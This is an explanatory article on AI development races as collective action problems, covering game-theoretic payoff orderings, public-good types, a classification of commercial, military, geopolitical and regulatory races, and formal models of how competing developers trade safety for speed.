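# AI races as collective action problems: the main types of race and how they have been modelled

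## What is a collective action problem, and when is a race one?

An AI race is a competition in which companies, laboratories or governments (the racers) try to build more capable artificial intelligence sooner than their rivals. Many writers on AI fear that racing pushes each racer into risks that all of them would rather avoid. For example, a company might cut its safety tests short because a rival is about to release a similar system. Social scientists call such situations collective action problems, and studied them long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In a collective action problem, each actor pursues its own interest, and the group ends up worse off than it could have been.

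If that diagnosis is right, better engineering will not be enough. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of the textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, argues that even if every AI system were reliable, developers and nations that each follow their own interest could together bring about results that none of them wants.

*Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) is a primer on collective action for readers from any discipline and a survey of earlier work that applied the idea to AI. De Neufville and Baum found that this literature was large, scattered and "generally poorly grounded in the broader social science study of collective action". Much of it dealt with races, both near-term ones between companies or armed forces and long-term ones towards far more advanced AI.

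The complaint has some merit, because the neglected work is old and extensive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces it back to Hobbes and Hume. Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Mancur Olson made group size central to a general theory of collective action in 1965, and Elinor Ostrom showed in 1990 that some communities manage shared fisheries and similar resources well without state control or private ownership. Someone who doesn't know this work can easily treat every race as the same game and look for a single solution.

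### Interests that converge and interests that diverge

De Neufville and Baum use "collective action" broadly, for any case in which the actions of two or more agents combine to produce a result. Sometimes the agents' interests mostly converge. De Neufville (2021), in his summary of *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of developers settling on a common platform, where everyone gains if all use the same one and nobody gains by using a different one. In a competitive race, by contrast, a developer may do better by skimping on safety even though the group would do better if nobody skimped. Collective action is generally easier when interests mostly converge than in a race of this kind.

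The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the phrase "collective action problem" more narrowly, only for cases of conflict. Two people who agree to meet at "the cathedral" and go to different cathedrals have a coordination problem, because they want the same thing and lack only information. Many real cases involve both. Developers may all want a common technical standard, for example, but each may want it to be its own, and the dispute can leave them with none.

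### Four games with two players

Game theory makes these differences precise. Suppose there are two racers, and each can either hold back or race. A company can hold back in this sense and still compete. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) counts a company as cooperating if it keeps its investment in safety, security and social benefit at an acceptable level, however hard it competes on research.

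Each player has four possible outcomes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) labels with the customary letters. A player gets R, the reward, if both hold back; T, the temptation, if it races alone; P, the punishment, if both race; and S, the sucker's payoff, if it holds back alone. How the players rank these four payoffs determines which game they are in.

| Game | Each player's ranking, best first | Stable outcomes (Nash equilibria without randomising) |
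|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Both hold back, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One races and the other holds back |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both race |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. It need not be good for anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects are held separately, and each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. But both would get lighter sentences if both kept silent than if both confessed. Confessing is a dominant strategy, which means it is the best choice for a player whatever the others choose. Racing is also dominant for a racer with these preferences, because the racer prefers T to R if the rival holds back and P to S if the rival races. But both racers prefer R, where both hold back, to P, where both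 race.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, doubted that people would actually reach this kind of equilibrium. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the colleagues did not always defect. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that this was not evidence of what is rational in a single play. The difference between repeated and single play matters whenever someone treats a long competition as one decision.

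The stag hunt is a problem of trust. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters have lost sight of each other, and each must decide whether to keep hunting a deer, which takes both of them, or settle for a hare. Each prefers half a deer to a whole hare. But a hunter who waits for the deer while the other chases a hare goes home with nothing, so the hunt can fail just because one hunter fears that the other will abandon it.

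In chicken, the worst outcome is that nobody gives way. The teaching text *Social Dilemmas* gives the example of a busy parent deciding whether to bring refreshments to a school party. The parent would most like somebody else to bring them, would next prefer to share the task, then to do all of it, and would least like to have no party.

Finally, deadlock has the same stable outcome as the prisoner's dilemma, with both players racing. But in deadlock, each player prefers this outcome to both holding back. The two therefore have no collective action problem with each other, even if their race harms other people.

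What a player expects of its rival matters in some of these games and not in others. Let p be the probability that a racer gives to its rival's holding back. In the formula of Askell and colleagues, rewritten in the letters above, holding back pays on average if

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

No value of p satisfies this in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, but a high enough value does in a stag hunt. With payoffs of R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, for instance, a racer should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Trust has the opposite effect in chicken, so building trust is not a remedy for every race. With T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, a racer should hold back only if it thinks its rival is less than half likely to do so, because it can exploit a rival that it trusts to give way.

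The formula also explains a small change that Askell and colleagues make to the definition of a collective action problem. The philosopher Jon Elster required that each player do better by defecting whatever the others do, which is true only of the prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues require only that each player do better by defecting given what it expects the others to do. Under their definition, two racers in a stag hunt who distrust each other also have a collective action problem, which goes away if they come to trust each other.

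### What kind of good is safety?

The games take the payoffs as given. To see where payoffs come from, economists look at what the group is trying to produce, and they ask two things about it. A good is excludable if its supplier can keep people from using it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* sets out the four combinations, and each has a fair example in AI:

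- An hour of computing time on a particular chip is a private good, both excludable and rivalrous.
- A training method that its owner licenses is a club good: the owner can refuse a licence, but one licensee's use takes nothing from another's.
- A public set of test questions for AI models is a common-pool resource. Anyone can take the questions, and each developer that trains a model on them spoils them a little as a test for everybody else.
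- A published technique for finding faults in a model is a public good, open to all and no scarcer for being used.

De Neufville writes that individual and group interests are easiest to align when a good is excludable and non-rivalrous, because the supplier can charge for it and one person's use leaves no less for others. These properties can change. Analogue radio was open to anyone with a receiver until technology allowed broadcasters to exclude people who had not paid, while a laboratory that publishes a method it used to license makes that method non-excludable.

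Protection from a disaster that would reach everyone is a public good in the strict sense, since nobody can be excluded from it. This creates a temptation to free ride by enjoying the safety that others provide. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) draw on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine how far AI safety fits this description. They note that some safety work also makes AI systems more capable, so a country that shares its safety methods may be handing over capabilities with military uses, a complication with no close counterpart in clean air.

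Collective action problems also differ in how separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two practically important alternatives to the simple sum that economists had long assumed. The group may get only as much as its least diligent member provides (weakest link), or as much as its most diligent member provides (best shot). Anomaly (2009), reviewing Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, gives examples from world politics. One country with the right missiles could divert an asteroid for everybody, polio eradication fails if a single country fails, and slowing climate change depends on the combined effort of many countries, though not all.

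All three rules apply in AI. Discovering a safety technique is a best-shot problem, because one laboratory can find it and publish it. Protection is a weakest-link problem if any one careless developer could release a system that harms the whole world. A shared record of accidents depends on the sum of contributions, because each developer that reports to it makes it better.

The rule can change the game even when costs and benefits stay the same. Suppose full protection is worth 3 to each of two laboratories, and doing its part costs each laboratory 2. Under any of the rules, each laboratory nets 1 if both do their part and 0 if neither does.

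Under the sum rule, one laboratory's effort provides half the protection, worth 1.5 to each. A laboratory that works alone ends with −0.5 and the idle one with 1.5, so the game has the payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma. Under the weakest-link rule, one laboratory's effort provides no protection unless the other also works, so a laboratory that works alone loses 2 and the idle one gets 0. This is a stag hunt, in which neither laboratory gains by shirking if it can rely on the other to work. Under the best-shot rule, one laboratory's effort provides full protection, so a laboratory that works alone gets 1 and the idle one gets 3. This is a game of chicken, except that a laboratory that works gets 1 whether or not the other works too.

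Laboratory experiments support this reasoning. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people take turns to contribute under each rule. Based on theory, they expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and their results strongly agreed. This is mildly encouraging for disasters that any one racer could cause, but less so if a racer already believes that some rival will be careless, because its own care would then make no difference.

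### When does a race do harm?

Racing is not bad in itself. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that AI races may bring socially beneficial forms of AI sooner. Askell and colleagues note that patent races speed up innovation, though they also duplicate work. Their best example is the price war. Companies that undercut one another all earn less than they would if they kept prices up, so they face a collective action problem, but their customers benefit from the lower prices. Antitrust law exists in part to stop companies from agreeing to keep prices up.

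A race starts to do harm when going faster sacrifices something that others value and the racer does not bear the full loss. Economists call this a negative externality: an undesired effect of a transaction on people who are not party to it, such as the smoke from a factory. Askell and colleagues mention software that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its biases harm defendants, who did not buy it, and its maker loses little from them unless buyers, courts or regulators penalize it.

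Whether the racers then have a collective action problem *with each other* depends on who gets hurt. If the harm reaches them too, or if they care about the people it reaches, they would all prefer a slower, safer race and have reason to seek one. If it falls only on outsiders, they may be content to keep racing, in which case the game between them is deadlock and someone outside the group has to restrain them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about the climate. Nations that persist through time will all end up worse off for having polluted, so they face a collective action problem. A generation of rich, elderly people that leaves the harm to its successors does not, and the entry calls that situation "worse than that".

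Askell and colleagues, all three of whom were at OpenAI, describe AI development as a collective action problem. Their account depends on their belief that many AI companies would prefer risk levels closer to what is best for society. A reader who thinks the companies are indifferent to risks borne by others has reason to expect less from cooperation among them and to ask for more from governments.

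### Remedies

De Neufville and Baum sort the proposed solutions into government regulation, private markets and community self-organising. In the games, a regulator's fine lowers the temptation payoff T until racing is no longer worthwhile, but the cost of inspection and punishment reduces the group's gain. Markets reward restraint when buyers will pay more for a safer product, but this requires buyers to know which product is safer, and few can judge the safety of a neural network.

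Self-organising means that the members of a group make rules and enforce them on one another. Askell and colleagues compare two industry schemes in the United States. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects reactors and spreads good practice among their operators, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, possibly because the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions. If so, the nuclear scheme's self-organising succeeded partly because of regulation. This would fit de Neufville and Baum's conclusion that no single type of remedy covers every case and that a mix will probably do better.

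States have no regulator above them, so the rules they agree on must create their own incentives to comply. Anomaly reports Barrett's comparison of two environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol, on gases that destroy the ozone layer, imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out, once enough others had signed. This addressed both the temptation to free ride and the fear of being the only one to comply. The Kyoto Protocol, on greenhouse gases, bound 38 wealthy countries and let more than 150 others free ride. Anomaly finds the comparison plausible but incomplete, because it does not explain why governments wrote the two treaties so differently. He attributes the difference partly to cost, since the ozone-destroying gases had cheap and effective substitutes and fossil fuels did not.

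## What kinds of AI race are there?

Which of these remedies can work for AI depends on who is racing and what they hope to win. People use "AI race" for several competitions that have little in common except that the competitors are in a hurry.

The simplest way to classify AI races is by time. De Neufville and Baum's review divides them into near-term races (corporate and military) and long-term ones. In a long-term race, developers compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI.

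Near-term races could affect long-term development, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute notes in its summary of the review. Better AI products attract investment, which pays for the chips and researchers that more advanced AI needs. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, so a company that improves such an agent to sell it also speeds up its own research. Military competition may also contribute to the long-term race by reducing the trust that two governments would need for an agreement about superintelligence.

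However, the division by time is less clear now. Many people expect AGI within a decade, and the companies that sell chatbots are often also trying to build AGI, so a single new model can advance a company in both races.

### Five questions to ask about a race

Besides their dates, AI races differ mainly in five ways: who is racing, what the prize is, whether there is a finish line, what the racers give up for speed, and who suffers if things go wrong.

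*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing exercise in which people play governments and technology companies. In these sessions, companies raced one another, and states raced either directly or by proxy, through companies they funded, bought from or partnered with. The difference matters because a government can restrain two companies on its own territory but not a rival state. In a proxy race, a government that might otherwise have restrained a company is supporting it.

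Companies also influence governments. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI war". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats this as part of a longer campaign by AI companies, which stood to benefit from the idea of a race with China.

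Racers can share some prizes more than others. Several companies can divide a market and all make a profit. Military advantage is relative, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Lasting dominance, if it is possible, can go to only one racer or alliance. Prestige can also be a prize. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites work on the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union that gives prestige a large role and suggests a parallel with AI.

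A race has a finish line if it ends once somebody has won. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) criticises American security circles for seeing AI competition as a sprint to AGI that will be decided within a few years. Its author instead expects a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies. A Lawfare article goes further, arguing that an AI arms race has no finish line short of conquest.

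To move faster, racers may give up testing, security against theft, or regulation. They may also give up something less obvious, such as a commander's time to think before responding to an attack.

Finally, a disaster may hurt only the racer that caused it (a private risk), all the racers (a shared risk), or only outsiders. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race for AI supremacy in which a developer that ignores safety may suffer a personal setback and lose its gains. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study states whose risky technologies can also endanger their rivals, for example by setting off an unintended crisis.

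### Five types of race

The answers to the five questions tend to come in certain combinations. The table lists five of these combinations, each a type of race. A real competition can belong to more than one type.

| Type | Who races | Prize | Finish line? | What racers give up | Who suffers if things go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial product race | Companies | Customers and revenue | No | Testing before release | The company, its users, sometimes outsiders |
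| Race to transformative AI | Companies, states, or states through companies | Lasting dominance | Yes, if arriving first is decisive | Safety research, testing, security | Potentially everyone, including the winner |
| Military arms race | States | Military advantage | No | Reliability of weapons, time for human decisions | Soldiers and civilians on all sides |
| Geopolitical innovation race | States with their companies and universities | Growth, status and security | No | International cooperation, ethical standards | Mostly citizens, at home and abroad |
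| Race to the bottom in regulation | Governments | A lead for national companies, or investment | No | Legal safeguards | The public, in any country the products reach |

The **commercial product race** is the most familiar. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in a single week the following February, Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, and Microsoft announced one for its search engine, Bing. Google's publicity showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and the share price of Google's parent company fell sharply. Most of the harm from this haste fell on the company itself, but it would have fallen on other people if Bard had, say, helped criminals write malicious software.

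The **race to transformative AI** has a much larger prize. Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Supporters of such proposals argue that AI that helps build better AI might improve so fast that the first country to have it would gain a decisive lead.

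Rendall and colleagues think a race of this kind would be dangerous in three ways. The rival might win. The race might cause a war, because a state that fears being overtaken has a reason to strike early. War is also more likely because AI is much harder to count than missiles, so both sides can more easily believe they would win. Finally, humanity might lose control of the resulting system, whoever built it. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke the race it fears.

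The value of winning is also disputed. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the measures a state could take to protect its nuclear deterrent. Others expect espionage to keep any lead short. If they are right, arriving first is worth much less, and there is no finish line of the kind shown in the table. But a race can still happen if governments believe that winning would be valuable.

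A **military arms race** is about weapons and the systems that direct them, such as the AI strike drones by the German company Helsing that were on display at a German armed forces innovation centre in February 2026 (Chatham House, 2026). According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), an arms race can make autonomous weapons less robust, because armed forces adopt them sooner. Faster weapons also give people less time in a crisis to find out whether an alarm is false, and some governments may be tempted to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which automated part of the decision to launch, is a precedent.

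It is less clear whether the competition in military AI counts as an "arms race". Paul Scharre, a writer on military technology, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the competition is real but does not meet the traditional definition. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), his reasons are that spending on military AI falls far short of the abnormal growth that marks an arms race, and that AI is a general-purpose technology that nobody can count like warships. Economists use "general-purpose technology" for technologies with very broad uses, and the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) gives electricity and telecommunications as earlier examples. Scharre thinks the competition is closer to an ordinary security dilemma, in which each state arms to protect itself and so alarms the other.

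Hatz's review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history similarly found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, though it could contain one in military applications. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* also notes that arms races are most dangerous between states that are already rivals, as the United States and China are.

Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, a German summary of their research on the arms race metaphor, propose the **geopolitical innovation race** as a better description of what governments are doing. They analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union, and distinguish this race from an arms race in four respects:

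- Both sides can gain from it, for instance through common standards, although it can also turn into a contest with a winner and a loser.
- The racers are networks of firms, ministries and universities, while an arms race is between states that act as single units.
- Governments want growth and status as well as security.
- They describe AI mainly as a key technology for the economy and society, and only now and then as a weapon.

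The trade in chips reflects mixed motives. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could export its H200 processors to China in return for a 25% fee on sales. Fortune (2026) reports that critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, accused him of selling out national security. The decision is easier to understand if the government also wants revenue and foreign customers for American technology than if it sees AI only as a weapon.

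The strategy papers are better evidence of how governments think, or want others to believe they think, than of what they do. Many of those that Schmid and colleagues cite also date from 2017 to 2021, and the researchers acknowledge that the American government and its technology industry have grown closer since 2025. The American plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the AI Race", and the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* criticises it for treating innovation as a zero-sum game.

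In a **race to the bottom in regulation**, governments weaken their rules, or decline to make any, because they fear that stricter ones would let another country take the lead. Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result of such arguments "Regulation Sacrifice", and accuses both officials and AI companies of strategically invoking national security to resist rules at home.

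A race of this kind can begin without any foreign government lowering its standards, if politicians believe one might or find it convenient to say so. Such a race also makes the other races harder to control, because the governments competing in it are the ones that would have to restrain the companies.

### Where other classifications cut differently

Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, also count five races, but all are between the United States and China. Four are races to innovate, which they equate with the race for AGI, to put AI to use in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through the economy, and to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and technical standards. The fifth is the race to the bottom, which they think should be avoided. They use the prize to divide what the table above treats as a single geopolitical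 innovation race. This is useful because a country can lead in one race and trail in another. Kahl and Mitre think the United States has a narrow lead in the most advanced models and a weaker position elsewhere. China, for example, leads the world in installing industrial robots.

Kahl and Mitre's race to the bottom is broader than the regulatory one, covering misuse, accidental escalation between armed forces, and loss of control of a superintelligence. But these are less a fifth contest than what may result from pursuing the other four too hard. Kahl and Mitre want the United States to win those four while cooperating narrowly with China on safety, and a government that tries to do both will sometimes have to choose between them. Their classification also omits any race between American companies. They treat OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as a national advantage, although the three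 compete with one another.

The Hoover Institution (2026) paper on AI and global security includes that competition, describing one race between about five companies and another between two superpowers. This division is cruder than Kahl and Mitre's list, but it shows why an agreement between the United States and China might not affect a race between companies in California.

The United States and China may have different goals. In a March 2026 Brookings Institution commentary, summarised in Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan observes that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI. He argues that Chinese companies compete more on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products. If so, neither country can assume that slowing down would lead the other to do the same.

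Writers on security divide AI races into even narrower types. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races*, a forum in the journal *Geopolitics*, describes overlapping competitions in areas such as nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare, rather than a single AI arms race.

Researchers disagree most sharply over whether to separate arms races from innovation races. Schmid and colleagues separate them because they think the language of arms races hides chances to cooperate and encourages governments to put speed before safety. Their research group, PEASEC, concedes in its notice *Arms Race or Innovation Race* that governments rarely use those chances. According to Hatz, Stafford and colleagues combine the two into a "technology race". It has the security dilemma of an arms race, in which power comes with a risk of catastrophe, and the uncertainty and first-mover advantage of a patent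 race.

Both choices are reasonable for their purposes. Someone studying what governments could gain by working together needs to consider trade and science. For someone studying when a state would deploy a dangerous system too early, it matters more that the motives can operate at the same time. However, this mixture of motives makes it risky to borrow a conclusion from either older literature.

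### Why results for one type do not carry over to another

A small calculation shows how much can depend on a single feature. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10. If both are careful, or both cut corners, each has an even chance of winning. A developer that cuts corners while the other is careful wins 80% of the time. But each developer that cuts corners has a 20% chance of causing an accident that does 20 worth of harm. Accidents don't affect who gets the prize, and the harm from two accidents adds up. Each developer's average payoff then depends on who bears the harm:

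| Who bears the harm | Both careful | Cuts corners alone | Careful alone | Both cut corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever caused it (private risk) | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Both developers equally (shared risk) | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Outsiders only | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

With private risk, each developer does better by being careful, whatever the other does. Shared risk creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cutting corners but both end up with 1 instead of the 5 they would each get if both were careful. If only outsiders suffer, each developer again does better by cutting corners, but the two end up no worse off than if both had been careful, so they have no reason to seek an agreement. The technology, the prize and the chance of an accident are the same in all three cases.

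If the harm doubles under shared risk, being careful becomes the better choice whatever the other developer does, because a developer's own share of the damage now outweighs the better chance of winning it would get by being careless. If only outsiders suffer, doubling the harm doesn't change the developers' choices. Greater danger can therefore make developers more careful in a race to a superintelligence that threatens its makers, but not in a product race that threatens only bystanders. Under private risk, where a developer bears all the damage it causes, doubling the prize instead of the harm would still tempt it to be careless.

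Published models differ in the same way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews several. In one by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms facing a shared risk of disaster choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. Perpetual racing is possible when the risk is low but not when it is high. Armstrong and colleagues study how the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. The two results are compatible, but neither is very informative about companies that can share a market and leave other people to bear the damage.

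Hostility between the racers also matters. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, if the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the state behind is not very capable. Companies usually compete for customers, while states may see each other's success as a threat to their survival, so evidence that companies show restraint would be weak evidence about states.

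Remedies, like predictions, do not carry over well from one kind of race to another. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which analyses a race between states to superintelligence, draws on work by Coe and Vaynman about why arms control treaties are rare. An inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it exposes the state's secrets. Treaties therefore have the best chance when inspectors can easily tell a military technology from a civilian one and when the technology is not closely integrated with the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition well. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also judges traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI, and suggests new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian uses.

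When two companies in one country are racing, the country's legislature can require both to run the same tests before release, so no treaty is needed. This remedy fails in a race to the bottom in regulation, because the legislature is itself competing with other jurisdictions.

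## Why would a developer give up safety to finish first?

A developer can trade a little safety for a little speed by running somewhat fewer tests than it would like. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. The journal *AI & Society* published the model in 2016, and others have built on it, including Bova, Müller and Harack in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

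In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system works. Every team gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's system works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hostility. A company that cares only about profit, and would earn nothing after either a defeat or a disaster, has an enmity of 1.

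### How much safety the teams give up

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. (They also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, or everyone's, and found both cases more dangerous.)

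The teams are identical, so they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. We can find s by considering a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε.

The cut raises all of the team's possible scores by ε, so with probability ε/µ the team gets a score that no rival can reach. Its chance of winning therefore rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's victory is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of se, so the average gain from the cut is εse/µ.

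The cut in safety does harm only if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. In that case, the cut raises the probability that the team's system causes a disaster by ε, so the average harm is ε/n.

Starting from complete safety, teams keep cutting as long as the gain exceeds the cost. They stop when se/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en) if µ is less than en, and s = 1 otherwise.

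For example, suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1.5. If both have a safety of 0.9, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.006 on average and loses 0.005, so both teams cut. They stop at a safety of 0.75, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005 and the risk of disaster is 25%. With five teams, safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%.

The cuts do not help anyone win, because everyone makes them. Each of the two teams still wins half the time, as it would if both were completely safe, but its average payoff is 0.375 instead of 0.5. With five teams, the average payoff is 0.06 instead of 0.2.

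### What capability, enmity and numbers do

The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Giving up all safety adds 1 to a team's score, while the most capable possible team is µ ahead of the least capable. If µ is close to 0, recklessness decides the race, and the teams take no precautions. If µ were 5, even the five teams in the example would be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues think little can be done about µ because it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

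Teams are completely safe until enmity exceeds µ/n, which is 0.75 in the two-team example. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

Enmity is likely to be low if the disaster is human extinction, because most people would find a rival's success much less bad. With an enmity of 0.05 and a µ of 1.5, it would take more than 30 teams to produce any risk. So unless µ is very small, the model predicts a dangerous race mainly when racers see defeat as a catastrophe, as two hostile states might, or don't expect a disaster to hurt them much more than losing would.

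More teams raise the risk because a team's own recklessness harms it only if it wins. A small cut in safety gains a team just as much however many rivals it has, but a team with many rivals seldom wins, so it has less reason to worry about the safety of its own system.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

Nobody can measure µ or s for a real laboratory, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing which changes make a race safer, and that use depends on how far its conclusions hold under different assumptions.

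In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams choose their safety levels once and at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach the same result gradually, with each cutting safety a little in response to the others. But teams that move gradually can also watch one another, and may avoid cutting safety for as long as their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that a model with a single choice rules this out. In their model, a firm can see its rival stop and then decide to stop too.

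Armstrong and colleagues also assume a single winner. Besides espionage, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt this. Rivals may discover the same capabilities independently, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reached the frontier in reasoning while spending far less on training than its rivals. Lowering the enmity in the model partly accounts for this. If the loser of a two-team race expects half of what the winner gets, then e is 0.5, and the teams in the example become completely safe.

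The assumption of a single winner can make a race look too safe as well as too dangerous. In the model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Suppose instead that every team eventually launches its system, and that each system can fail independently. With an enmity of 1, the teams choose the same level of safety as before, because a team that has lost has nothing left to protect. But the risk of at least one disaster rises from 25% to 44% with two teams, and from 70% to more than 99% with five.

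In the model, safety work only slows a team down. But some safety work also improves the product, for instance by making it do what its users ask. If a unit of safety reduced speed by only half a unit, the effect would be the same as doubling µ. The two teams would be completely safe, and the risk with five teams would fall from 70% to 40%. This helps only with the kinds of safety that customers notice, so a company has no such reason to guard against a rare disaster that would not show up in ordinary use.

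Finally, the model assumes that the teams are alike, so it leaves out a motive that doesn't depend on enmity. Suppose that a team with a safety of 0.9 faces a rival with a safety of 0.3, and that neither cares which of them wins. The careful team values its own victory at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.3, so it has a reason to give up some safety to finish first. A developer that believes it is the most responsible may therefore race as hard as one that wants only to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a preliminary analysis of a similar problem, the "Saviour's Trap", which can arise when racers invest different amounts in safety research.

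### How much of the racing does the prize explain?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, drops the assumption that losing teams are harmless. In its model, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what every laboratory stands to gain. The laboratories still race, mainly because each bears only part of the danger that its speed adds and is more likely to win a commercial prize if it arrives earlier.

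Gan tries to separate these motives using a scenario with three laboratories. The probability of catastrophe is 75% when they race and about 4% under a common rule that limits how much computing power each puts into research. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of this gap if Gan does it first. It closes less if Gan first makes each laboratory bear all the danger it adds, and the average over the two orders is 65%. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, the average is 44%.

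These figures call for some caution because Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose to put half their computing power into research. Any speed that the other motives cannot explain is therefore attributed to the contest. Still, if the prize matters anywhere near this much, changing it could make a race a good deal safer.

### When losers have to pay too

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model pay nothing to take part, but real developers spend heavily on chips and researchers and don't get the money back if they lose. Economists call this an all-pay contest. Naudé and Dimitri (2020) used this kind of contest to study who would enter a race for AGI and what governments could do about it.

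In their model, a team that invests x while its rival invests y wins with probability

ax/(b + x + y).

Here a is the best chance of success that the team's technology allows, and b is the difficulty of the research. Because the research is difficult, both teams may fail. Each team wants the highest chance of winning it can get without expecting to lose money. If the prize is worth 1 and each unit of investment costs k, a team breaks even when the two teams' total investment reaches a/k − b. Naudé and Dimitri call this number the team's competition coefficient.

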